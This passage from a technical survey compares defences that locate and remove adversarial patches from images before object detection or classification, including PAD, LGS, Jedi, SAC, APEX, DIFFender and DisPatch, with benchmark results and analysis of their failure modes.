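PAD treats a mask as part of a patch if the fraction of its pixels that are hot in the heat map exceeds 0.5. Suppose a person is holding a patch of 2,500 pixels, of which 2,000 are hot. The patch's own mask has a fraction of 0.8, so PAD removes all 2,500 pixels, including the 500 that the heat map missed. If the person's mask has 12,000 pixels and 2,300 of them are hot, the fraction is 0.19 and the person stays. But a mask for the upper body with 4,000 pixels and the same 2,300 hot ones has a fraction of 0.575, so PAD would remove the upper body too. Zheng and colleagues saw PAD misclassify people as patches in their physical tests, although they didn't trace the cause to this step.

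The fixed proportion of hot pixels also sets a rough limit on patch size. If a fifth of the image is hot, a single mask covering more than two-fifths can't be half hot, unless the clean-up has enlarged the hot area. Jing and colleagues claim that PAD doesn't limit how much of the image patches can cover, but this arithmetic contradicts that for very large patches.

SAM doesn't have to recognise adversarial patches, and any segmentation model with similar abilities could replace it. However, using SAM adds another model that an attacker could target. In *Robust SAM* (2025), attacks on SAM reduced the overlap between its masks and the true masks to 0.26.

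### Removal without reconstruction

PAD sets every pixel inside its masks to black, then runs the detector. Jing and colleagues call this inpainting, although the black fill doesn't resemble the missing scene. Of the five operations described earlier, PAD performs localisation and masking but omits the detection decision and restoration. The detector runs only once because PAD doesn't need its output to find the patch.

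When black fill covers the patch in a hiding attack, the detector has to recognise the person from the parts that remain visible, such as the head and legs, which detectors can often do. The supplement to *PAD* compares black fill with a simple inpainting method that continues surrounding structures into the hole. Across five detectors and nine patches, black fill gave the higher mAP in 38 of 45 comparisons. This doesn't show that black fill would also beat a modern generative network.

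### Tests on pasted patches

Jing and colleagues worked mainly with INRIA Person, a collection of pedestrian photographs, and used only its 288 test images because PAD needs no training. They tested five detectors, Faster R-CNN and four versions of YOLO, against 11 patches. Two were squares of noise, 75 and 100 pixels wide, in the top left corner of the image. Three were printable patches from Thys and colleagues, and six were natural-looking pictures produced by a generative network. They placed these nine on nearly every visible pedestrian and scaled them to the pedestrian's size.

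The table gives mAP in per cent, before and after PAD. OBJ is a printable patch that suppresses the detector's score for whether any object is present, and P1 to P6 are the natural-looking patches.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 96.13 → 96.11 | 96.42 → 96.08 | 95.72 → 96.17 |
| Noise, 100 pixels | 3.84 → 96.26 | 64.04 → 96.51 | 37.78 → 93.03 |
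| OBJ | 50.37 → 84.55 | 44.07 → 85.84 | 28.47 → 84.01 |
| P1 | 60.70 → 68.40 | 51.48 → 78.00 | 35.96 → 42.01 |
| P4 | 73.52 → 87.56 | 78.67 → 89.13 | 38.30 → 78.97 |
| P6 | 47.66 → 83.23 | 66.70 → 86.13 | 36.58 → 61.08 |

PAD's almost complete recovery from the noise patch is less impressive because the patch sits in a corner, where it usually hides nothing the detector needs, and because the older local gradient smoothing defence does about as well with Faster R-CNN, at 96.06. The patches on people are a harder test. Averaged over P1 to P6, PAD raises mAP from 65.2 to 83.5 for Faster R-CNN and from 34.8 to 62.9 for YOLOv5s. It beats the competing defences by more than 10 points on average, but both detectors remain well short of their clean-image results.

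PAD finds patches the same way whichever detector it protects, so the gap between Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5s probably has more to do with how well each detects people when PAD misses a patch or leaves a black rectangle across the body.

The choice of photographs also made a large difference. T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between detectors, reduced YOLOv2 to 17.05 mAP on INRIA, and PAD raised it to 74.93. On pictures of people from COCO, a larger and more varied collection, the same attack reduced the same detector to 10.56 mAP, and PAD raised it to only 30.93. No other defence exceeded 15.32 on the COCO pictures. The INRIA figures may therefore not be typical.

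Jing and colleagues also measured localisation recall, the share of patches for which the mask covers at least half of the patch's area. With Faster R-CNN, recall was 100% for both noise patches, between 64.51% and 86.24% for the printable ones, and between 31.16% and 81.49% for the natural-looking ones. P1 had the lowest recall and, with Faster R-CNN, the smallest gain in mAP among the patches on people. Jing and colleagues attribute some of the misses to tiny patches on distant pedestrians, which are easy to mistake for background.

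PAD's results also fit Zheng and colleagues' finding that accurate localisation doesn't guarantee protection. Of the three printable patches, the one with the lowest recall (64.51%) had the highest mAP after the defence (88.95).

### What each cue contributes

In the ablation on YOLOv8n, mAP averaged over five of the pasted patches was 78.6 when PAD used only the mutual information heat map, 84.0 when it used only the recompression heat map, and 84.4 when it used both. Fusing the maps raised mAP by less than half a point over recompression alone.

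PAD's more useful cue is a difference in processing history between the patch and the rest of the image. Pasting a newly generated patch into an old photograph creates this difference, but photographing a printed patch does not. This limits what the digital results can show about PAD's performance with a street camera.

The ranking of the two statistics reverses on photographs of printed patches. APRICOT is a public collection of 1,011 photographs, each containing a printed patch made for an appearing attack. With Faster R-CNN on the development set, the attacks succeeded 3.03% of the time with mutual information alone, 4.54% with recompression alone and 2.27% with both. For YOLOv3 and YOLOv8n, mutual information alone did slightly better than the combination.

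The baseline for PAD's 2.27% is already low. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) reports that the APRICOT patches succeed only 7.97% of the time against an undefended detector. Its own defence, SAC, trains a network to segment patches and lowers the rate to 2.17%. PAD nearly matches that rate without training on APRICOT's patches, an advantage SAC had. The samples also appear to be very small, since PAD's three Faster R-CNN percentages match 3, 4 and 6 successes out of 132. If those are the counts, the full method and mutual information alone differ by only one or two photographs.

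Jing and colleagues then ran their own physical test. They printed nine patches, P1 to P6 and the three from Thys and colleagues, and filmed people holding them in five indoor and outdoor scenes. From the videos they selected 1,100 images in which the attacks worked relatively well. With YOLOv8n as the detector, PAD gave a better trade-off between precision and recall than Jedi or SAC, and SAC's curve was identical to that of the undefended detector. Selecting images this way makes the test of patch removal demanding, but the results can't be used to estimate how often PAD would remove something harmless from an ordinary scene.

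### What "no training" buys and what it leaves to chance

PAD needs no examples of attacks, so it doesn't have to be retrained when a new style of patch appears. SAC's network, trained on noise-like patches, found all the noise patches on INRIA, but for five of the six natural-looking patches it located fewer than 2%. PAD used the same settings for every patch and detector, and for the photographs of printed patches. Jedi, by contrast, relies on the typical entropy of clean images and patches, and Jing and colleagues had to adjust its parameters for some attacks.

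Unlike a trained patch detector, PAD does not learn from examples of attacks. Its two statistics measure whether a region differs from its surroundings, and many harmless regions do. A broadcaster's logo or a caption pasted over a video has its own compression history. A poster, a shop window display or a television screen shows content unrelated to the wall around it. Video compression can also assign different quality to different parts of a frame, and recompressing the footage can leave further differences. Any of these could produce a compact hot region that matches a SAM mask. PAD has no equivalent of Jujutsu's transplant test, which checks whether a region changes a model's output.

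The clean-image results on INRIA give only limited reassurance. PAD's largest loss across the five detectors was 0.36 points of mAP, on YOLOv2. But the test measures only how well the detector finds people, so blacking out a poster or a shop sign doesn't lower the score unless it also obscures a person. In a driving system, PAD could black out road signs, which are flat printed panels that often look very different from the trees or sky behind them.

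## Other ways to locate a patch, and how they compare

Some other defences locate a patch by measuring sharp detail or disorder in the pixels, but hand-chosen measures like these tend to flag busy scenery too. Others train a network on examples of patches, and the network tends to miss patches that don't resemble those examples.

### Sharp detail and disorder

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, looked for places where brightness changes abruptly between neighbouring pixels. Their gradient is a property of the picture alone, unlike the gradient in Jujutsu's saliency map, which measures how a classifier's score responds to each pixel. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) computes the size of the change at every pixel,

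‖∇x‖ = √[(∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²]

where a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions, and rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. It then divides this map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets every block with an average of 0.1 or less to zero. The remaining map, g, determines how much LGS suppresses each pixel:

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λg)

The strength λ is usually 2.3, and λg can't exceed 1. A pixel with a value of 0.8 and a gradient g of 0.3 drops to 0.8 × (1 − 0.69), or about 0.25. A pixel turns black where g is above about 0.43. The method darkens sharp detail instead of blurring it, despite its name.

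Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, placing patches near the border so that they seldom hid the main object. The largest patch, covering 4% of the image, reduced the classifier's accuracy from 75.61% to 0.78%, and LGS restored it to 69.37%. On clean images, LGS lowered accuracy to 71.05%. Reducing λ to 1.5 limited that loss to about three points, but accuracy against the largest patch fell to only 55.67%. In the same test, Hayes's blind saliency defence lowered accuracy on clean images much further, to 52.77%.

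Leaves, gravel and printed text also have strong gradients. When Liu and colleagues applied LGS to clean COCO photographs, their detector's mAP fell from 49.0 to 42.7. LGS also has trouble with smooth patches, which are now common because many attacks penalise abrupt changes with a term like the L_tv used by Thys and colleagues.

*Jedi* (2023) uses entropy instead:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of pixels in a small window that have the value i. Entropy depends on which values occur and how often, regardless of their arrangement. A checkerboard of black and white pixels has very strong gradients but only 1 bit of entropy. A gentle ramp through 16 equally common greys has weak gradients and 4 bits. Smoothing a patch therefore doesn't necessarily hide it from Jedi.

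The pseudocode in *SpaNN* shows how Jedi turns entropy into a mask. Jedi computes a heat map of entropy, sets a threshold based on the entropy of clean images and discards everything below it. The remaining spots may cover only parts of a patch, so Jedi completes the patch's shape with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. Jedi then fills the masked region from its boundary inwards with weighted averages of nearby pixels. The Jedi paper reports that the method detects 90% of patches on average.

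According to *Saliuitl*, many earlier defences are weak because they rely on a fixed threshold for one characteristic of the input, such as entropy. An entropy threshold high enough to avoid flagging a hedge or a crowd may also miss a plain-looking patch.

### Learning from examples

Liu and colleagues' defence, SAC, trains a segmentation network called U-Net to label each pixel as patch or background, instead of relying on a measure chosen by hand. The network first learned from 50,000 images containing patches made to attack an object detector. It then went through self adversarial training, in which the training program creates patches that the network fails to mark, then teaches it to mark them. This needs no human labels because the program chooses where to paste each patch.

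The segmenter may still leave holes in its mask. SAC's second stage, shape completion, assumes that the patch is a square and looks for every square that roughly matches the mask. For a square of side s, the test is

d(M̂, M_s) / s² ≤ γ

where M̂ is the segmenter's mask, M_s is the candidate square and d is the number of pixels on which they disagree. SAC covers every candidate that passes.

Suppose a patch measures 100 by 100 pixels. The segmenter marks 7,000 of its 10,000 pixels, leaving small holes throughout, and wrongly marks 500 pixels elsewhere. Its mask differs from the true patch by 3,000 + 500 = 3,500 pixels, or 0.35 of the patch's area. If γ is at least 0.35, the true square is among the candidates and SAC removes the entire patch.

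This guarantee is weaker in practice because the right γ is unknown. SAC tries 0.1, then 0.37, then higher values until some square passes. Suppose the segmenter marks a perfect 75-pixel square inside the 100-pixel patch. That smaller square passes at 0.1, so the search stops there. The true square, with a disagreement of 0.44, never becomes a candidate, and most of the patch's outer border remains.

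With 100-pixel patches on COCO photographs, SAC raised mAP from 14.4 to 45.0, while LGS reached 35.2. SAC left the score on clean images unchanged at 49.0. When the patch attacked the segmenter as well as the detector, self adversarial training helped more than shape completion. It raised mAP from the basic segmenter's 18.7 to 40.5, and shape completion added another 3.5 points. SAC also worked on circles, triangles and other shapes, because it combines the completed squares with the segmenter's original mask.

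Like SAC, *PatchZero* (2022) trains a network to mark patch pixels, but it fills them with the mean pixel value instead of black.

Ad-YOLO (2021) adds a "patch" class to the YOLOv2 detector, so one network finds both people and patches with little extra computation. NAPGuard (2024) is a separate patch detector designed to catch natural-looking patches as well as conventional ones. Its training set, GAP, has 9,266 images with 25 types of patch.

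Both return rectangular boxes. Zheng and colleagues argue that this makes NAPGuard worse at handling irregular patches, but their figures show only a small effect. Detectors protected by NAPGuard scored 78.54 AP against a square patch and between 74.09 and 77.36 against circular, dog-shaped and cartoon-patterned ones. The score was much lower, at 52.21, against AdvCloak, a rectangular patch made by a different attack, so unfamiliar content seems to have mattered more than shape.

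### APEX: searching inside candidate boxes

In *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (2026), Wang, Ni and colleagues kept much of PAD's design but tried to make small patches easier to find. A 32-by-32-pixel patch covers 0.6% of a 416-by-416-pixel image, so the background can obscure its unusual statistics. The same patch covers 5% of a 100-by-200-pixel crop around the person wearing it.

Their defence, APEX, gets these crops from the detector it protects. A hiding attack has to push a person's score below the reporting threshold, typically 0.5 or higher, but usually doesn't push it close to zero. APEX runs the detector with a threshold of 0.1, merges overlapping boxes and searches each one separately. At this threshold, YOLOv3 found 96.84% of the labelled people in INRIA but only 80.88% of those in COCO. APEX can't find a patch on a missed person unless the patch falls inside another box. Lowering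 the threshold to 0.025 raised the COCO figure to 93.59% but produced more boxes to process.

APEX makes two heat maps of each crop. For the first, it blurs the crop, which weakens fine natural texture but leaves a patch's larger blocks of colour. It then computes

Heat = E × (1 + 0.5 H)

where E is the mutual information between neighbouring windows and H is the local entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The printed formula has the same unexplained sign as PAD's: a patch with low mutual information would score low, yet APEX keeps the high-scoring pixels.

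The second map highlights irregular edges. It measures the strength and direction of every edge at three image scales and gives a high score to places where either changes abruptly. This is meant to catch patches whose colours match the background.

APEX averages the two maps, keeps the 15% of pixels with the highest values and uses SAM to find exact outlines, as PAD does. A segment counts as a patch only if these pixels cover more than 70% of it, compared with 50% in PAD. APEX then enlarges the mask by 1% and fills the masked area using LaMa, a pretrained inpainting network that draws on a wide area of the image. The detector then runs again on the repaired image.

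An ablation shows that the blurred map finds many of the patches, while the edge map mainly keeps APEX from masking too much harmless area. With both maps, APEX located 82.42% of one set of conventional patches and masked too much harmless area in 5.63% of images. Without the blurred map, it located only 61.90% of the patches. Without the edge map, it located 93.72%, but the share of images with excessive masking rose to 23.97%.

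Wang and colleagues tested APEX on INRIA, COCO and a collection of thermal images, using five detectors and eight attacks on person detection. Its mAP, averaged over the detectors, exceeded PAD's by 1.7 points for conventional patches, 9.7 for natural-looking ones and 16.6 for infrared ones. The infrared figure overstates APEX's advantage because PAD did poorly on those patches, where APEX led SAC by 7.5 points.

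APEX also located more patches than the other defences. A patch counted as found when the mask's overlap with it exceeded 0.5. Against LAP, an attack that produces flower and cartoon designs, APEX found 62.33% of patches, compared with 39.98% for PAD, 5.68% for Jedi and 1.42% for SAC. The setting closest to driving used street scenes with rain, fog and darkness, with patches pasted onto pedestrians and other objects. There, APEX found 71.93% on average and PAD found 62.19%, so even APEX missed more than a quarter of the patches.

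In the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 28 cm square at distances of 1 and 3 metres. The attack was weak even without a defence, succeeding less than 30% of the time. With YOLOv3 at 1 metre, APEX reduced the success rate from 29.71% to 3.74%, Jedi to 4.71% and PAD to 6.54%. SAC had no effect with any of the five detectors. Clothing made some difference to APEX, with attacks succeeding 6.97% of the time when the patch was worn on a checked shirt. Very dark scenes and patches shaped like people could defeat APEX.

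APEX took between 6.94 and 9.21 seconds per image on one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. Wang and colleagues brought the average down to 1.21 seconds per image by processing different images on eight cards. This increases throughput, but each image still takes just as long to process.

### Eleven defences on the same images

Most of these results come from tests designed by the inventors of one of the competing defences. In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attacks and 11 object detectors to make 94 types of patch, then applied each type to 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO, producing 94,000 images. For hiding attacks, they put a patch on every labelled person. They made each patch with full access to a particular detector, which makes the attack as strong as possible.

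The collection is less varied than it appears, because eight attacks account for 88 of the 94 types, and three of those eight are versions of T-SEA. All the hiding attacks target people, so the results may not apply to road signs or vehicles.

The table gives AP for people, averaged over the detectors. The lowest score is the worst result across all combinations of hiding attack and detector.

| Defence | How it locates a patch | AP under hiding attacks | Lowest AP | AP on clean images |
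|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74 | – | 92.70 |
| NutNet | Areas an autoencoder can't rebuild | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
| PAD | Mutual information and recompression | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
| LGS | Strong local gradients | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Ad-YOLO | Extra "patch" class | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
| SAC | Trained segmentation | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
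| Jedi | High entropy | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |

The top three averages are within 0.6 points of each other, so their order means little. Their lowest scores differ more. NutNet never fell below 55.79, while PAD fell to 40.99 against one attack on the detector CenterNet. But NutNet can also lower a detector's score under attack, as it did for YOLOv7, which scored 65.14 without a defence and 63.66 with NutNet.

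LGS comes fourth, ahead of several newer methods, but in a modified form. Zheng and colleagues found that its darkening step couldn't remove modern, smoother patches, so they replaced it with the fill they used for other defences. Its score therefore shows that strong gradients are still useful for finding patches, but doesn't measure how well the original LGS performs.

The trained methods, SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, hardly affect performance on clean images because they seldom mark anything when no patch is present. LGS and Jedi lower it by five or six points because ordinary scenes also contain sharp or disorderly areas.

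A separate comparison used T-SEA patches to test the two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. With one patch and YOLOv3, they scored 68.50 and 69.16, compared with 87.42 for NutNet and 32.20 without a defence. Both scored lower than the best other defences, but they offer proofs within their stated limits.

The defences ranked differently against appearing attacks. Zheng and colleagues used photographs without people and added a patch that imitates a person, so a lower AP is better. AP was 35.43 on undefended YOLOv2, and both PAD and NutNet reduced it to zero on all six detectors tested. Ad-YOLO reduced it only to 35.13 on YOLOv2, because it classified the patch as a person, and increased it on the other five detectors. The test may favour defences that mask too much, since the photographs contained no real people to cover by mistake.

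### When a better mask gives a worse result

NAPGuard's accurate masks didn't always lead to better detection. Against TC-EGA, which creates repeating textures for clothing, the overlap between mask and patch was 0.49 for NAPGuard and 0.21 for PAD, but the protected detectors scored 68.20 AP with NAPGuard and 72.78 with PAD.

The overlap measure counts a harmless pixel covered by mistake and a patch pixel left exposed as equally bad, but the two errors may not affect a detector equally. Suppose a patch has 2,500 pixels. A mask that covers all of it and 7,500 pixels of the wall behind it has an overlap of 2,500 / 10,000, or 0.25. This mask removes the attack and probably leaves the person recognisable. A mask that covers exactly half the patch and nothing else scores higher, at 0.5, but leaves the other half in place. In practice, Zheng and colleagues found that PAD often included large areas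 of background and SAC produced smaller masks.

Locating a patch accurately also can't recover what it hides. The defences located large patches more accurately than small ones, but the detectors performed worse after large ones were removed, presumably because less of the person remained visible.

### Why natural-looking patches are hard to find

Zheng and colleagues used two attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, that produce pictures of dogs. GNAP uses a generative adversarial network, and DM-NAP uses a diffusion model. SAC raised AP by 12.22 points against T-SEA but made almost no difference against GNAP or DM-NAP. NAPGuard was designed for natural-looking patches, yet its gain fell from 42.64 points against T-SEA to 7.78 against GNAP and 2.78 against DM-NAP. The gain fell partly because the dog pictures were weaker attacks. They left undefended detectors with more than 70 AP, so there was less to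 recover.

Earlier work had attributed the difficulty to natural-looking patches having less high-frequency content (fine, sharp detail) than conventional ones. Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies in both kinds and found little difference.

They then compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of pictures differ in the features that a trained image network extracts from them. For patches made to attack the detector DDETR, the distance from T-SEA was 61 to the patch of Thys and colleagues, and 107 and 119 to the two dog pictures. Conventional patches thus resemble each other, and a defence trained mainly on them has little basis for recognising a dog picture as a patch.

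Zheng and colleagues list one exception to this pattern, but it supports their explanation. The TC-EGA patch made for YOLOv2 doesn't look natural, yet its distance from T-SEA was 163. NAPGuard scored only 47.48 AP on it, compared with 72.87 on T-SEA, so an unusual patch can evade a trained defence even if it doesn't look natural.

Training on a wider range of patches should help if the problem is that patches are unfamiliar. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their new dataset, and AP rose by an average of 15.09 points over seven attacks. The average gain was 9.6 points for the five attacks included in the training images and 28.7 points for the two left out, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. These gains varied widely, with SAC improving from 4.17 to 71.29 against AdvCloak but Ad-YOLO only from 18.29 to 22.36.

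Retraining on photographs of patches can improve or worsen detection, depending on the dataset. Retraining NAPGuard on the smaller APRICOT collection reduced its score against AdvCloak from 52.21 to 43.85, while retraining it on the new dataset raised the score to 73.16.

### PAD and printed patches

Zheng and colleagues ran a physical test by printing 30 types of patch and capturing 540 frames with an iPhone at different distances, angles and light levels. The attacks were strongest when the patch faced the camera and weaker from farther away. Most defences that did well on digital images also did well here, but many other defences overtook PAD. PAD removed the patches, but it often removed the people too.

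This is probably because PAD keeps the highest-scoring fifth of every image, even when printing and photographing a patch has weakened the recompression cue. If the patch doesn't stand out, more of that fifth has to come from elsewhere. It can include a clothed person against a plain wall, who also differs from the surroundings. SAM then outlines the person accurately, and PAD blacks out the whole area.

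Wang and colleagues also saw PAD cover parts of people's bodies. In their physical test, attacks succeeded more often against PAD than against Jedi with all five detectors and at both distances. Jing and colleagues had found the opposite in their physical test, but used only images in which the attacks worked relatively well.

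## What to put where the patch was

After masking a patch, a defence must fill the masked region with new pixel values. Using a constant colour takes almost no computation, while running a generative network takes much more. The extra computation helps only if the perception model needs the missing image content and the network restores it.

### Four ways to produce the pixels

Constant fill writes the same value into every masked pixel. PAD uses black, and NutNet uses mid-grey (128 in each colour channel). This adds no false scenery, but it leaves a flat shape with sharp edges.

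Classical inpainting, which Jedi uses, fills the hole from its border inwards with weighted averages of nearby known pixels. Suppose a missing pixel has one known neighbour with a value of 40 at a distance of 1, and another with a value of 100 at a distance of 3. If each weight is the inverse of the distance, the pixel becomes (40 + 100/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 55. This extends the surrounding colours into the hole, but it can't rebuild a wheel that the hole covers completely.

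GAN inpainting fills the hole using what a network has learned from other images. PICNet, the network in Jujutsu, models p(x_c | x_m), the distribution of plausible contents x_c for the hole given the visible part x_m. During training, PICNet encodes the true missing pixels as a compact code and learns to rebuild the whole image from that code and the visible part. It also learns to infer suitable codes from the visible part alone, because the true pixels are unavailable when it repairs an attacked image. To make the repair, it samples one of these inferred codes and turns it into pixels. Different samples give different fills, which may be plausible but wrong.

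Diffusion inpainting uses a network trained to remove noise. The training program adds random noise to a picture and minimises

L = E ‖z_t − z_θ(x_t; t)‖²

where x_t is the picture after t steps of added noise, z_t is the actual noise and z_θ is the network's estimate of it. To fill a hole, the model starts from noise and removes it over several steps, with the mask and the visible pixels as additional inputs. Latent diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which reduces the computation.

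### What the GAN adds in Jujutsu

Chen and colleagues compared PICNet, a GAN, with masking alone on the same attacked images. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with PICNet first and masking alone second. The columns differ in how much of the suspect box Jujutsu masked.

| Dataset | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.98 / 58.15 | 69.70 / 69.32 | 73.52 / 70.48 | 77.47 / 75.24 |
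| ImageNette | 21.72 / 34.60 | 85.17 / 90.98 | 94.73 / 94.53 | 95.51 / 94.19 |
| CelebA | 34.00 / 41.91 | 51.40 / 46.00 | 51.81 / 45.27 | 64.56 / 48.12 |
| Place365 | 16.58 / 63.39 | 74.03 / 74.47 | 75.04 / 74.53 | 81.39 / 75.12 |

With the whole box masked, the GAN did better on all four datasets, by an average of 6.56 points. Much of that average comes from CelebA, where the gain was 16.44 points, compared with only 2.23 on ImageNet. A classifier can often recognise an object from the parts outside the box, but the identity of a face may depend on features inside it. An empty hole therefore does the most damage on faces, although faces are also hard for PICNet to restore.

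At 25% masking the order reverses, and masking alone works better than inpainting. Jujutsu masks pixels at random, so three quarters of the patch's pixels remain, scattered through the box. PICNet uses those adversarial pixels as context, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it can't reconstruct the original content from them. The fill probably resembles the patch and partly repairs it, whereas masking alone leaves holes that disrupt the pattern.

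Jujutsu's label check supports this explanation. On ImageNet, the transplant test flagged 96.94% of the attacked images. After 25% masking, 53.71% were still flagged with the GAN and 81.56% without it. The GAN therefore left the attacker's label in place on about 43% of the images, compared with 15% for masking alone.

Patch pixels that the mask misses may still interfere at higher masking percentages. On Place365, the GAN's lead was half a point at 75% masking and more than six points at 100%. On CelebA it rose from 6.54 to 16.44 points, but there was no such rise on ImageNet. If a mask misses much of the patch, a constant fill may be safer than a generated one.

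Masking too much also lowers accuracy. In the printed-patch test, which used an enlarged box, robust accuracy fell from 95.32% with half the box masked to 81.87% with all of it masked. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to worse restored images, since PICNet had to fill in much more of the picture.

### Why detectors often manage with black

For object detectors, Zheng and colleagues compared black, grey and inpainted fills across nine defences. Black did better than grey, while inpainting gave mixed results. They concluded that the fill mattered little overall compared with how well the defence found the patch. In their view, a defence only has to stop the patch from influencing the detector, not recover the original pixels. They also note that software often pads images with a constant colour before detection, so a uniform area isn't unusual input.

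These results contrast with Jujutsu's, probably because the tasks differ. An ImageNet classifier has to choose among 1,000 labels, and the hole may cover the detail that separates two similar ones. A person detector only has to detect a person and roughly locate them, and a visible head and legs are often enough for that.

This reasoning is weaker for small or partly hidden objects. The hiding tests scale each patch to the person wearing it, so some of the body usually stays visible. If a parked car already hides a pedestrian's legs, a black rectangle over the torso leaves the detector with much less of the body to detect. Reconstruction might help there, but it would also have less of the person to use as context.

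### DIFFender

*DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses one diffusion model both to find the patch and to fill the hole. The work started from DiffPure, an earlier defence that adds noise to the whole image and then removes it, so that small adversarial changes disappear with the noise. DiffPure failed against patches because the patch survived when little noise was added, and the scene lost its structure when a lot was added.

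At a noise ratio of about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, most of the scene came back intact, but the patch area differed noticeably from one denoised copy to another. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned what real pictures look like and can't produce a good estimate for a pattern outside that range. DIFFender uses this difference to build a five-step defence.

1. It adds noise to the image at a ratio of 0.5.
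2. It predicts the clean image in a single step, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt.
3. It subtracts one prediction from the other, repeats this three times, averages the differences and applies a threshold.
4. It smooths the resulting mask and enlarges it slightly, so that the edges of the patch don't remain.
5. It fills the masked area using the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion, with a second prompt such as "clean".

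In symbols, the mask is

M̂ = Binarize[ (1/m) Σ (x_a^i − x_b^i) ]

where x_a and x_b are the predictions with and without the prompt, and m is 3. The fill uses the full sequence of denoising steps, so DIFFender runs it only when it has found a patch.

Kang and colleagues then replaced each written prompt with 16 adjustable vectors and tuned them on only eight attacked images. The tuning loss has terms for mask accuracy, for how closely the restored pixels match the clean image, and for how similar the internal features of the two images are. Against the patch of Brown and colleagues, tuning raised the robust accuracy of the classifier Inception-v3 from 77.9% to 88.3%. Without the mask term, accuracy was 76.2%, so better localisation accounted for much of the benefit.

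The main test used 512 ImageNet images that the classifier had labelled correctly. With the patch added and no defence, Inception-v3 got none of them right. SAC, which fills the patch area with black, reached 84.2%, about four points below DIFFender. Against RHDE, an attack that uses realistic stickers, DIFFender's lead was larger, at 53.5% to SAC's 41.0%. On clean images, SAC was slightly ahead, at 92.8% to DIFFender's 91.4%.

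These comparisons mix the quality of the mask with the quality of the fill. To isolate the fill, Kang and colleagues kept DIFFender's mask but set the masked pixels to zero instead of restoring them. Across two classifiers and four attacks, robust accuracy fell by 1.2 to 5.5 points. Accuracy on clean images fell by 5.1 points with both classifiers, so restoration helped about as much without an attack as with one. DIFFender sometimes masks harmless parts of an image, and the generated fill limits the damage.

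### DisPatch

In *DISPATCH*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) reverse the usual detect-then-restore order when defending object detectors. Their defence, DisPatch, regenerates the whole image before looking for the patch, then uses the new pixels only where they differ most from the old ones.

An inpainting model needs some visible pixels as context, so DisPatch works in two passes. It resizes the image to 512 by 512 pixels and divides it into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells, each 16 pixels wide. In one pass, the model fills the white cells using the black cells as context. In the other, it fills the black cells using the white ones. Combining the generated cells gives a complete new image:

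Ĩ = Ĩ₀ ⊙ m₀ + Ĩ₁ ⊙ m₁

where m₀ and m₁ are the two checkerboard masks and Ĩ₀ and Ĩ₁ are the filled images.

DisPatch then measures how far each pixel's colour has moved, D = ‖I − Ĩ‖₂. A patch pixel that changes from (1.0, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.5, 0.2) has moved by √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. A wall pixel that changes from (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.53, 0.54) has moved by only 0.05. After blurring the distances to reduce noise, DisPatch sorts them into two groups with k-means clustering. If the group averages are 0.5 and 0.05, the dividing line is halfway between them, at 0.275.

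The mask A marks the pixels in the high-distance group, and the detector receives

Î = A ⊙ Ĩ + (1 − A) ⊙ I

Ma and colleagues call this stage rectification. It matters because regeneration also alters real objects. YOLOv3's mAP against the printable patch of Thys and colleagues was 85.3 on fully regenerated images and 90.3 with rectification.

DisPatch does not decide whether an image contains a patch. Its clustering always splits the pixels into two groups, so it replaces something in practically every image. In a clean example from Ma and colleagues, it replaced pixels along some edges.

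Each checkerboard pass also leaves half of the patch visible as context, much like Jujutsu's 50% masking. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that traces of the pattern can remain in the output, although the patches usually no longer fool the detector. Using 8-pixel cells reduced mAP against the same patch from 90.3 to 74.7. Ma and colleagues attribute this drop to a lack of context, which fits the smaller drop on clean images, from 93.4 to 87.5. Surviving patch detail next to each cell may also have lowered mAP on the patched images.

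Ma and colleagues tested three hiding attacks on the pedestrian photographs in INRIA. Averaged over three detectors, mAP was 68.6 without a defence, 87.2 with PAD and 89.3 with DisPatch. Average recall was higher with PAD (68.1%) than with DisPatch (66.7%). This measure averages recall over several thresholds for how closely a box must fit, so with DisPatch the detectors may have missed more people or drawn less accurate boxes.

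Ma and colleagues also kept DisPatch's mask and changed only the fill. The table shows mAP in per cent, first with grey fill and then with regenerated content. The natural-looking patch comes from a GAN, and the texture imitates patterned clothing.

| Images | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.9 → 93.4 | 93.6 → 96.5 | 92.8 → 95.4 |
| Printable patch | 89.7 → 90.3 | 87.2 → 93.2 | 87.3 → 93.2 |
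| Natural-looking patch | 78.0 → 84.0 | 84.6 → 90.6 | 85.9 → 92.5 |
| Clothing texture | 79.9 → 87.3 | 79.1 → 81.4 | 78.5 → 90.9 |

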